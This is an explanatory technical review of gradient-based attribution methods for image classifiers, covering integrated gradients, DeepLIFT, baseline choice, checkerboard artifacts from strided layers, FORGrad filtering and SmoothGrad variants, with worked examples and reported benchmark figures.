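Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients in the 2016 experiments. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the language model predicted "than" with a probability of 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, whereas its integrated-gradients score was 0.66, and the integrated-gradients scores for all four words added up to 0.532. On 82 of 100 photographs, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside hand-drawn boxes around the object, and the average difference between the methods was 8.4%. Blacking out the tenth of the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients scores also lowered the class score more than blacking out the tenth ranked highest by plain gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, however, that blacked-out images look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the network was not trained on similar images.

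### DeepLIFT's finite differences

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, takes one large step instead of the many small ones. It runs the network on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and records the value of every unit. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each non-linear unit with the ratio Δy/Δx, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the unit's input and output from their reference values.

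In the flat network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is therefore ½, although the derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Multiplying this ratio by the weights along the path from each input to the output gives (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½, so each input gets half of the output. Integrated gradients gives the same result.

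Finite differences also remove the jumps described in the previous section. A ReLU with a bias of −10 returns 0.01 when its input is 10.01. Gradient × input gives that input a score of 10.01, compared with 0 for an input just below the threshold of 10, whereas DeepLIFT gives it 0.01. Using a reference also lets DeepLIFT avoid a different failure, discussed later, that affects several modified backward rules.

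The weakness of this shortcut is that the scores can depend on how someone built the network as well as on what it computes. For example, these two networks give the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the ratio rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a basic requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores, since training can produce either network by accident.

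The ratio rule also gives the smaller of two inputs all the credit when the output is their minimum. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule called RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and averages over the order in which they are added. In this case, it gives each input half the credit. RevealCancel isn't always better, because it can credit inputs that never pushed a unit over its threshold. In an experiment with simulated DNA, using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and the ratio rule in the convolutional layers gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel throughout.

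### The choice of baseline

Both remedies measure the change in output from a baseline, so the choice of baseline can determine the score. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the correct score is 0.993 from a baseline of 0, 0.075 from a baseline of 0.5, and −0.007 from a baseline of 2.

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, just as gradient × input does to any pixel whose value is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a camera get no attribution, even though they help make it look like a camera.

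Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. The score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to push its "elephant" score to zero, and the map would then contain traces of the microscope and the alteration. A black image and random noise both contain no signal. Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this is an advantage in appearance rather than accuracy. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the input. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what difference one wants to measure. For DNA, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

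### What the flat part of the path adds

The straight path climbs from the baseline and then crosses the plateau that caused the original problem. The plateau can produce larger scores than the climb, even though the output hardly changes there. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They computed integrated gradients for the correct class's logit on 2,500 ImageNet images, starting from a grey baseline, and split each path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. By completeness, the scores from the late part add up to only 10% of the rise. Yet in all three networks they were larger overall than the scores from the early part, as measured by the square root of the sum of their squares.

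| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of late scores divided by size of early scores | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of full map and early map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of full map and late map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

This is possible because a flat output requires only that the contributions cancel. If two features increase at the same rate and their derivatives are 3 and −3, the output stays constant while one feature's score rises and the other's falls. Individual derivatives are smaller on the plateau than on the climb but still far from zero, and the plateau is usually longer than the climb.

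Late scores appear to be mostly noise, but perhaps not entirely. Their maps look grainier, change more when the input changes slightly, and rank pixels less well. Miglani and colleagues greyed out pixels from the top and from the bottom of each ranking and measured the area between the two output curves, where 0 means the ranking carries no information. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the early scores, 0.25 for the full map and 0.16 for the late scores, so the late scores still contain some information. The test may also favour the early scores, because greying out pixels moves the image towards the grey baseline near which their gradients were computed.

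Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output along the path and, if there is a long plateau, comparing the full map with one made from only the early part of the path. Using the probability instead of the logit does not reliably fix this, because it multiplies the gradient by P(1 − P), which suppresses the plateau's contribution if P ends up near 1 but is largest if P levels off near one half.

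*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) likewise concentrates on the part of the path where the logit changes quickly. In one of its examples, the gradient at α = 0.02 alone appears to explain the decision very well. With a black baseline, though, that is the gradient for an image at 2% of its normal brightness, and the user may not have wanted to know how the network responds to such a dark image.

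### Changing the path or the weights

Guided IG keeps the endpoints of integrated gradients but changes the path between them. At each step it moves the features whose derivatives are currently smallest, so the path tends to avoid places where the gradient is large and possibly erratic. Completeness still holds, as it does for any path. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which proposes a competing method, this path can lose useful gradients along with the noisy ones. On all six ImageNet classifiers tested in the paper, Guided IG produced less noisy maps than integrated gradients but did worse in the deletion test. It was also about 20 times slower per step, because each point on the path depends on the one before.

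*IG2* (2024) changes both the baseline and the path, and builds both from gradients. Its example is an output that depends on the larger of two features. On the straight path, x₂ is always the smaller feature and scores zero, but it gets a non-zero score with the new path and a baseline of (0, 1). Because the example changes the path and the baseline together, it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the path.

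Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) keeps the path but changes how each step's credit is divided. It divides the change in the output over one step, δf, among the features in proportion to their squared derivatives. On a flat step δf is zero, so no feature gets any credit, whereas integrated gradients would still record large scores that cancel out. On each of the same six classifiers, IDGI beat integrated gradients in both the insertion and deletion tests. But its maps overlapped less with the outlines of the objects, because it put most of the credit on a few isolated pixels.

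### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, or ERIG, also divides up δf, but it uses a softmax to spread the credit more evenly. If gᵢ is the derivative for feature i at one point on the path, the feature's weight there is

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

and its score is the sum of wᵢ δf over all the steps. The formula comes from choosing the most even weights, in the sense of highest entropy, whose average squared derivative still reaches a set threshold. The temperature τ controls how much the weights favour features with large derivatives.

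A single step with three features shows how the methods differ. If the derivatives are 3, −1 and 0, and each feature increases by 0.2, the output rises by 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4.

| Method | Derivative 3 | Derivative −1 | Derivative 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.600 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.4 |
| IDGI | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.4 |
| ERIG, τ = 100 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.4 |

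Squaring removes the sign, so IDGI and ERIG give positive credit to a feature that lowered the output. ERIG also gives some credit to a feature with no effect, because exp(0) is 1. At τ = 100 the three scores are nearly equal, so the map shows almost no contrast.

The paper proves a bound on how much the scores can change when the input moves by a small amount η:

‖ΔERIG‖ ≤ (L_f + ½L_g|Γ|) ‖η‖ (1 + R).

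Here L_f limits how fast the output can change, L_g limits how fast the gradient can change, and |Γ| is the length of the path. The part before the brackets containing R covers changes in the network's response along the path and does not depend on τ. R covers changes in the weights and, apart from a term that vanishes with η, equals

R = L_f² L_g |Γ| / (2τ(L_f + ½L_g|Γ|)).

Doubling τ therefore halves this part of the bound. The bound is smallest when τ is infinite, where every pixel has the same score, so it can't be used to find which temperature gives a useful map. Computing L_f and L_g for a deep network is also impractical.

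The temperature therefore has to be set by trial. The paper tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3, which was near the best for matching object outlines and for the insertion and deletion tests. It compared temperatures on three of the six ImageNet classifiers later used to compare ERIG with other methods. A suitable value also depends on the units of the input. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative is 255 times smaller and its square about 65,000 times smaller, so τ = 3 would give a far more even map.

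ERIG's headline results cover eleven networks, six tested on ImageNet images and five on photographs of pets. All of them compare it with the next-best method:

- **Faithfulness:** The average lead on ImageNet was only 0.44%, and on the pet photographs ERIG was 0.40% behind.
- **Localisation:** ERIG was about 24% better on average. The overlap with the object was still low: on ResNet101 it was 0.16, against 0.13 for SmoothGrad, where 1 would be a perfect match.
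- **Stability:** ERIG was about 47 times better on average. Two of the three stability scores depend on the absolute size of the attributions. On ResNet101 ERIG's lead was about 116-fold on one of these, but 12-fold on the score that corrects for size, and a perfectly uniform map would also do well on such tests.

On ResNet101, a variant that restores the sign of each derivative raised the overlap from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowered the insertion score from 0.49 to 0.31, which shows that the two measures can conflict.

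ERIG is still sensitive to the choice of baseline. Different plain colours gave similar faithfulness and localisation. Replacing black with random noise cut the overlap on the transformer EVA-02 from 0.13 to 0.03 but hardly changed it on ResNet101. Using a random plain colour for each image made ResNet101's maps about a hundred times less stable.

The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in ReLU networks it can jump. In the two-unit network from the start, the gradient jumps from (7, −4) to (1, −1) at x₂ = 2, so no finite L_g exists. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* avoids this problem by applying the theorem to a slightly blurred version of the network. Reducing the blur brings that version closer to the real network, but the paper's upper bound on L_g then grows without limit. ERIG's measured stability on ResNet101, which uses ReLUs,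 is about as good as on networks with smooth activations, but the theorem does not explain why.

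## Grid patterns from pooling and strided convolution

Integrated gradients and its variants combine gradients from many points, so they cannot remove a pattern that all the gradients share. Convolutional networks create such patterns when they reduce the resolution of an image. A typical classifier takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and halves the height and width of its feature maps (the grids of values that its layers compute) five times, down to 7 by 7. The backward pass enlarges the gradient at each of these steps, and each enlargement can leave a regular grid pattern in it.

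### A grid from one layer

In a small example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), the input is a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel is 1. A 2 by 2 convolution kernel moves across it two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the windows don't overlap. The kernel's lower-right weight is −1 and the other three are 1.

Each of the 64 windows returns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the outputs sum to 128. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, so its derivative is the one weight that multiplies it. The gradient of the sum is therefore 64 copies of the kernel laid side by side, with −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the rest. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied once by each of the four weights, and its derivative would be 2.

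The image is uniform, so nothing in it explains the grid. The gradient is still exact. The function is linear and each lower-right pixel has a weight of −1, so raising one by any amount lowers the output by the same amount. The map misleads because people expect its bright and dark spots to correspond to something in the image, but this grid would stay in place if the image shifted by a pixel.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains the general cause of these grid patterns. The backward pass of a convolution is a transposed convolution, the operation many image generators use to enlarge a picture. Each incoming value adds a scaled copy of the kernel to the larger grid. If the kernel's width is not a multiple of the stride, the copies overlap unevenly. With a 3 by 3 kernel and a stride of 2, a quarter of the pixels lie under four copies, half under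 two and a quarter under one.

Some kernels leave no grid. If a one-dimensional convolution with kernel (a, b, c) and a stride of 2 receives a gradient of 1 at every output, its input pixels alternately receive b and a + c, so the grid vanishes only if b = a + c, as in (1, 2, 1). Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, state that in general the kernel must be the convolution of a block of ones, as wide as the stride, with some other kernel. A trained kernel is unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so they put a fixed blur before each strided convolution, which ensures that the combined kernel does. On CIFAR-10 the blur also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 81.2% to 86.2%. They credit the cleaner gradients, but the blur also changes the forward pass, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

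### Max-pooling, average-pooling and skipped positions

If a gradient of 8 reaches a 2 by 2 pooling window, average-pooling passes 2 to each position, whereas max-pooling passes all 8 to the position that held the largest value. Average-pooling is a strided convolution with equal weights, so it meets the condition for leaving no grid. Max-pooling produces a less regular pattern than a checkerboard, because the position of the largest value varies from window to window. Odena and colleagues saw this disorganised high-frequency noise in gradients and believed that max-pooling caused it.

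A 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads only one position in four, so the other three quarters get no gradient from it. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. In these networks, the layers are normally on skip connections, so the unread positions can still get a gradient through the other branch of the block.

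The same paper used gradient descent to reconstruct a picture from the activations of an untrained ResNet34. The result was noisy, but the noise disappeared when the network used bilinear downsampling, which computes each new value as a weighted average of its neighbours. When a second network evaluated such reconstructions, they scored relatively better if that network also had strided convolutions, presumably because both networks give little weight to the same pixels.

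The forward pass also depends on the grid. Keeping only every second column turns a pattern of alternating 1s and 0s into solid 1s, or into solid 0s if the image shifts by one pixel. Engineers call this confusion of fine patterns with coarse ones aliasing. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier could in principle learn filters that prevent aliasing, but did not prevent it in its intermediate layers.

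### Measuring the grain layer by layer

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Broad patches can be represented by waves with only a few cycles across the image, while grain and grids require waves with many cycles. For instance, a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels completes 112 cycles across 224 pixels.

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues used this transform to compare attribution methods. They averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions and over 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A slope closer to zero means the maps contain more fine detail. Gradient methods gave grainier maps than perturbation methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. This comparison alone is weak evidence about the network, because perturbation methods usually alter whole regions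 at once, which makes their maps smooth whatever the network does.

To find the source of the grain, Muzellec and colleagues measured the gradient at every layer of a ResNet50. The slope jumped at each pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within each block. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same trend, so the cause must lie in the architecture. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced the fine detail in the gradients.

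The jumps are weak evidence because, as Muzellec and colleagues warn, slopes from feature maps of different sizes are not comparable. Comparing two networks at the same layer is sounder, but the ResNet50 experiment still cannot isolate the effect of max-pooling, because the modified network also used average-pooling in place of strided convolutions.

VGG16 gives a cleaner test because it reduces resolution only by max-pooling. Fine detail again increased at each pooling layer, and average-pooling reduced it. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less fine detail than with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. Skipping positions therefore adds to the problem caused by sending the whole gradient to the largest input in each window.

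### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues propose a remedy called FORGrad. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes all frequencies above a cut-off, and transforms the rest back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient.

Each combination of network and attribution method has its own cut-off. Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then tested the filter on 1,280 other ImageNet images, with these results for ResNet50:

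| Method | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered | Seconds per 100 images (filtered, except RISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

RISE, a perturbation method, still scores highest, but it takes about 700 times as long as the filtered plain gradient and 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the input rather than the average, gains nothing from the filter. Adding noise to the input already acts as a low-pass filter, according to *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), yet SmoothGrad gains more from FORGrad than any other method.

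Filtering the finished map instead of the gradient raised SmoothGrad's score only to 0.32. The order matters whenever a map uses absolute values. In the 16 by 16 example, each block's gradient averages 0.5 because the −1 cancels one of the 1s, but its absolute values average 1.

The filter removes grids along with any other detail of the same size. In one of the paper's examples, which uses gradient × input, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. That cut-off removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels, including grids that repeat every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels.

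The filter helped less on other architectures. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, it lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On a vision transformer, which has no pooling layers, it raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. *DAVE* (2026) includes a low-pass filter designed for vision transformers.

### Choosing a filter by its score

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised faithfulness, then used the same measure to report their results. Using separate images for the two steps guards against a cut-off that suits only one set of images, but not against flaws in the measure itself. Not filtering was also one of the options, so the chosen filter could not lower the average score on the images used to choose it. Gains on similar images are therefore unsurprising and don't show that the deleted waves were noise.

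The size of the gain also depends on how the test fills in missing pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad's score improved only from 0.18 to 0.21. The plain gradient's score still rose from 0.17 to 0.28, but the whole gain came from insertion, which rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion worsened slightly from 0.08 to 0.09.

Smoothing may improve insertion scores for a reason unrelated to accuracy. It gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so the test restores connected patches instead of scattered dots, and a classifier may recognise a patch sooner. Muzellec and colleagues checked for a bias towards smooth maps by scoring random ones. Smooth blobs in random places scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered across the image scored 0.041, so smoothness alone does not produce a high score. But a randomly placed blob often misses the object, so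 this check can't show whether smoothing inflates the score of a map that already highlights the object.

An independent measure would help. The filter made the plain gradient more stable under noise, but blurring tends to do that to any map. The filter hardly affected μFidelity, a score that favours grainy maps. None of these scores compares the map with the location of the object. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) advise checking any method tuned on insertion against a separate measure, because better insertion scores did not consistently bring better localisation in their experiments.

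### Do the deleted waves carry information?

Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the deleted waves carry no information, using a test that involves neither insertion nor deletion. For a small change ε in the input, the gradient predicts the new output:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x).

Replacing the gradient with filtered versions left the prediction error close to its original value, whereas replacing it with zeros, random noise or shuffled values increased the error much more.

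The result of such a test depends on the direction of ε, which the paper's description does not specify. In the 16 by 16 example, a filter that removes the grid leaves a gradient of 0.5 at every pixel. If every pixel brightens by 0.1, the output rises by 12.8, as the filtered gradient predicts. If only the lower-right pixel of each block brightens by 0.1, the output falls by 6.4, but the filtered gradient predicts a rise of 3.2.

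A smooth change cannot reveal the effect of the gradient's high frequencies, because their positive and negative contributions cancel. The test therefore does not show that the high frequencies are uninformative for every change, although it does show that the low frequencies are informative, since the filtered gradients beat the zero gradient by a wide margin.

Adversarial attacks alter an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. Odena and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that these attacks might be more effective when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) later argued for a link and proposed blurring before each reduction in resolution. If the link is real, a filter that hides the grid also hides one of the network's weaknesses.

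### Replacing the strided layers

One can also alter the layers that produce the grid instead of filtering the gradient. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) did this by running the backward pass with a stride of 1. *Smooth Deep Saliency* compares three newer methods. It draws its maps at hidden layers. If the checkerboard is removed, these maps are less noisy than those at the input and more detailed than those at the last convolutional layer.

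The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution except the first with a 3 by 3 convolution of stride 1, bilinear downsampling, and another 3 by 3 convolution. Training adjusts only these new convolutions, so that their output matches that of the layer they replace.

The backward hook keeps the original network but changes its backward pass. It makes four copies of the gradient leaving each strided convolution, shifts them by zero or one pixel in each direction, and averages them. In the 16 by 16 example, every pixel then gets a value of 0.5.

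The forward hook applies the same shifts to the layer's input and averages the outputs. The backward pass then computes the true gradient of this altered network, whose accuracy can be measured.

| Compared with the original network | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy on ImageNet (originally 73.3%) | 73.1% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Reduction in the roughness of gradient maps | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
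| Change in insertion score (higher is better) | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
| Change in deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

Roughness here is total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels. The insertion and deletion figures are averages for DeepLIFT maps at the hidden layers of three ImageNet networks.

The backward hook does not alter the forward pass, so the network's accuracy would stay the same whether or not the hook's maps describe the original network. The forward hook applies the same averaging to the forward pass, and the large loss of accuracy on ResNet34 shows that this averaging is a substantial change.

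The surrogate's outputs are much closer to the original's, but its gradients may still differ. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Training the surrogate to match the original outputs could therefore remove a real sensitivity to fine patterns with hardly any effect on accuracy.

The deletion scores suggest that something like this happened. Herdt and colleagues think the scores worsened because strided convolution makes the original network rely on some pixels more than others, while the surrogate relies on them more evenly. If so, part of the grid accurately showed which pixels mattered more to the original network.

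Mehrpanah and colleagues make this objection to smoothing methods in general. They treat a smoothed map as an explanation of a substitute network. Their "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the smoothed map and the original network's map. It measures how much fine detail a method removes, but not whether that detail mattered.

Herdt and colleagues also tested the surrogate on microscope slides of tumours. For a classifier trained on Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph-node slides, the surrogate's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Its maps outlined cell nuclei in an early layer and filled in whole nuclei in a deeper one, where the original maps showed strong checkerboard noise. On a private set of slides, the surrogate's maps highlighted individual nuclei and then the structures the nuclei form. The surrogate's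 maps are easier to read, but the original network had the best insertion score on Camelyon16.

The maps depend on what the network has learned. When Herdt and colleagues randomised a ResNet34 layer by layer, the scores generally got worse. But even with every layer randomised, the deletion score stayed slightly better than that of a pure noise map, so the architecture also has some influence.

### Building a network without the grid

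Training a network without the cause of the grid gives a cleaner map of the same network that makes the predictions. For any given input, a B-cos network acts as a linear function, so its output splits into a contribution from each pixel without a separate attribution method. Strided convolutions still produce a grid in these contributions. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) describes B-cos networks trained without the cause of this grid.

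Arya and colleagues replaced each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by a gentler reduction in resolution. One version, BlurPool, blurs the feature map before dropping positions. The other, ASAP, deletes the frequencies that the smaller map can't represent. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on chest X-rays.

For a ResNet50 trained to detect pneumonia, the overlap between the saliency map and the radiologists' boxes rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with BlurPool and 9.6% with ASAP. However, the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP. The two scores can disagree because the overlap score counts only pixels at least half as bright as the brightest one. A few bright grid points can push most of the map below that threshold, so removing them can raise the overlap even if no more of the evidence lies inside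 the boxes. With ConvNeXt-base, a larger network, both scores improved.

The change had little effect on pneumonia detection, where accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with one method and 79.9% with the other. Performance fell more on a second set of X-rays, in which the ResNet50 had to recognise 14 findings. Mean average precision, which measures how highly the model ranks the correct findings, fell from 53.5% to 47.8% with BlurPool and 47.6% with ASAP.

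### When filtering erases real detail

A low-pass filter distorts a saliency map most when the output depends on something thin, such as a hairline fracture, a pen stroke or the border of a cell. Suppose the gradient is 1 along a vertical line one pixel wide and 0 everywhere else in a map 224 pixels across. A filter that keeps only waves of up to 10 cycles per image retains 21 of the 224 horizontal frequencies, counting both directions and the constant, so the line's peak falls from 1 to 21/224, or about 0.09.

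The filter weakens the signal from an edge even more. A network that detects edges can have a positive gradient on one side of an edge and a negative gradient on the other. If these gradients form two adjacent lines of 1 and −1, the filter leaves only about 1% of their original height. A feature the network depends on heavily would then look unimportant in the map.

Networks do appear to use such detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the spectra of some gradients rise again at the highest frequencies, most clearly for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They suspect that the networks rely on the edges of objects. A 2-pixel grid would also add power at these frequencies, so the spectrum alone isn't enough to tell whether the rise comes from edges.

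Yavari and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their attribution method perturbs the coarse and fine frequencies of an image separately. On two of five ImageNet architectures, it scored best on the insertion metric when it gave more weight to the fine frequencies. This result suggests that no single filter suits every network, although it concerns frequencies in the image rather than in the gradient.

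Shifting the image can help separate a grid from real detail. A grid from strided convolution stays aligned with the network's layers when the photograph shifts by a pixel, while a response to a fracture moves with the fracture. DeepDream, a program that alters a picture to excite a network's units, shifts the picture slightly at each step, which cancels part of the checkerboard, as Odena and colleagues note. For an attribution, one can average the gradients of several shifted copies after moving each gradient back into place. This preserves thin features better than a low-pass filter does, but the average no longer shows how the network responds to the photograph in its original position.

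## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad, the most common remedy for grainy and unstable saliency maps, also averages gradients over altered copies of a photograph, but it adds random noise to the pixels instead of shifting them. For an input x, it draws n noise images ε₁, …, εₙ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, adds each one to x, computes the gradient at every noisy copy, and takes the mean:

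SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ).

The usual settings come from *SmoothGrad*, where they were chosen by eye. It recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, but notes that the best level depends on the image. Beyond 50 copies, the maps hardly seemed to change. For 200 randomly chosen images, the averaged maps looked more coherent than maps from plain or integrated gradients, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, published eight years later, still uses 10% noise and 50 copies.

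Fifty copies require fifty forward and backward passes. In the weather-forecasting network described earlier, Essafouri and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds for a plain gradient and 7.42 seconds for SmoothGrad with 20 copies.

Sampling error falls slowly as the number of copies increases. If a pixel's derivative varies between copies with standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean over n copies is about s/√n, which is 0.14s for 50 copies and 0.10s for 100. A map can therefore look stable at 50 copies even though the random error is larger than the average derivative at many pixels.

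### The gradient of a blurred function

With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad would give the exact gradient of a different function. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. Averaging and differentiating can happen in either order, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε).

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result as a convolution of the gradient with a Gaussian. The convolution blurs the function rather than the photograph, so f_σ gives each image the average output for its noisy copies.

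A single unit, f(x) = ReLU(x), shows the effect. Its smoothed derivative is the probability that x + ε is positive. With σ = 0.2, this is 0.69 at x = 0.1 and 0.31 at x = −0.1, although the unit is off at −0.1. Essafouri and colleagues call such responses phantom activations and regard the paths they open as spurious. The correct derivative at −0.1 is 0 for the original function but 0.31 for the smoothed one, because the unit switches on in 31% of the noisy copies.

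SmoothGrad also removes the gradient jump in the two-unit network introduced at the start. With σ = 0.1, moving x₂ from 1.99 to 2.01 while x₁ stays at 1 changes the smoothed gradient only from (4.11, −2.55) to (3.89, −2.45). The smoothed gradient is much more stable, but the original network has neither of these gradients at any input.

For that network, the averages can be calculated from the probability that each gate is open, without sampling. Hill and colleagues extend this to deep networks with SmoothDiff, which calculates expected derivatives at the non-linear layers and leaves the linear layers unchanged. Deep networks are harder because the same noise affects gates in several layers, so the average of a product of gates usually differs from the product of their averages.

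Smoothing also makes maps harder to manipulate. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes attacks that alter an image so that its map resembles a chosen target. When the maps came from a smoothed version of the network, they resembled the target less, and the changes to the images were more visible.

### Which variations survive the averaging

Smoothing does not affect all of a network's responses equally. Suppose the output depends on one pixel as f(x) = sin(ωx), where a larger ω means that the output rises and falls more often as the pixel gets brighter. Differentiating gives ω cos(ωx), so the gradient exaggerates rapid variations in proportion to ω. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the result by e^(−ω²σ²/2), because the peaks and troughs of a rapid wave cancel. The smoothed gradient is therefore

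ω e^(−ω²σ²/2) cos(ωx).

The factor in front of the cosine is small for very slow and very fast waves. It peaks at ω = 1/σ, where its derivative with respect to ω, (1 − ω²σ²) e^(−ω²σ²/2), is zero. Engineers call this a band-pass filter, and σ determines which frequencies it passes.

The choice of band can determine which pixel looks most important. One example is f = sin(x₁) + sin(5x₂) + sin(20x₃) at the point where all three pixels are zero. Each pixel can change the output by the same amount, but at a different rate.

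| Pixel | Plain gradient | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (ω = 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| x₂ (ω = 5) | 5 | 4.85 | 3.03 | 0.00002 |
| x₃ (ω = 20) | 20 | 12.1 | 0.007 | about 0 |

The third pixel is the brightest at σ = 0.05, the second at σ = 0.2 and the first at σ = 1.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* develops this analysis for gradient methods in general. It proves that differentiation amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over any noise distribution with a density suppresses them. These frequencies describe how the output varies with a pixel's value, whereas the frequencies FORGrad filters describe patterns that repeat across the image. The paper reports that fine spatial detail tends to produce rapid variation in the output too, but either can occur without the other.

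### Squares and variances

When a derivative changes sign between copies, the average can be close to zero even if the derivative is large in every copy. Squared SmoothGrad avoids this by squaring the derivatives before averaging them. VarGrad uses their variance instead, which equals the average square minus the square of the average.

| Derivative across the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
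|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 in half, −3 in half | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 in half, 0 in half | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

VarGrad gives a score of zero to any feature with a constant slope, even if that feature determines the whole output. For a linear model, the entire map would be blank. VarGrad therefore shows where the gradient varies, which may or may not be where the input most affects the output.

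Squaring the gradients improved the scores in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. On a vision transformer, it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375 and lowered its deletion score slightly, from 0.213 to 0.209. But the unsquared maps ranked pixels by signed values, so the gain may come partly from ignoring the sign rather than from squaring before averaging.

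### A squared map that contradicts itself

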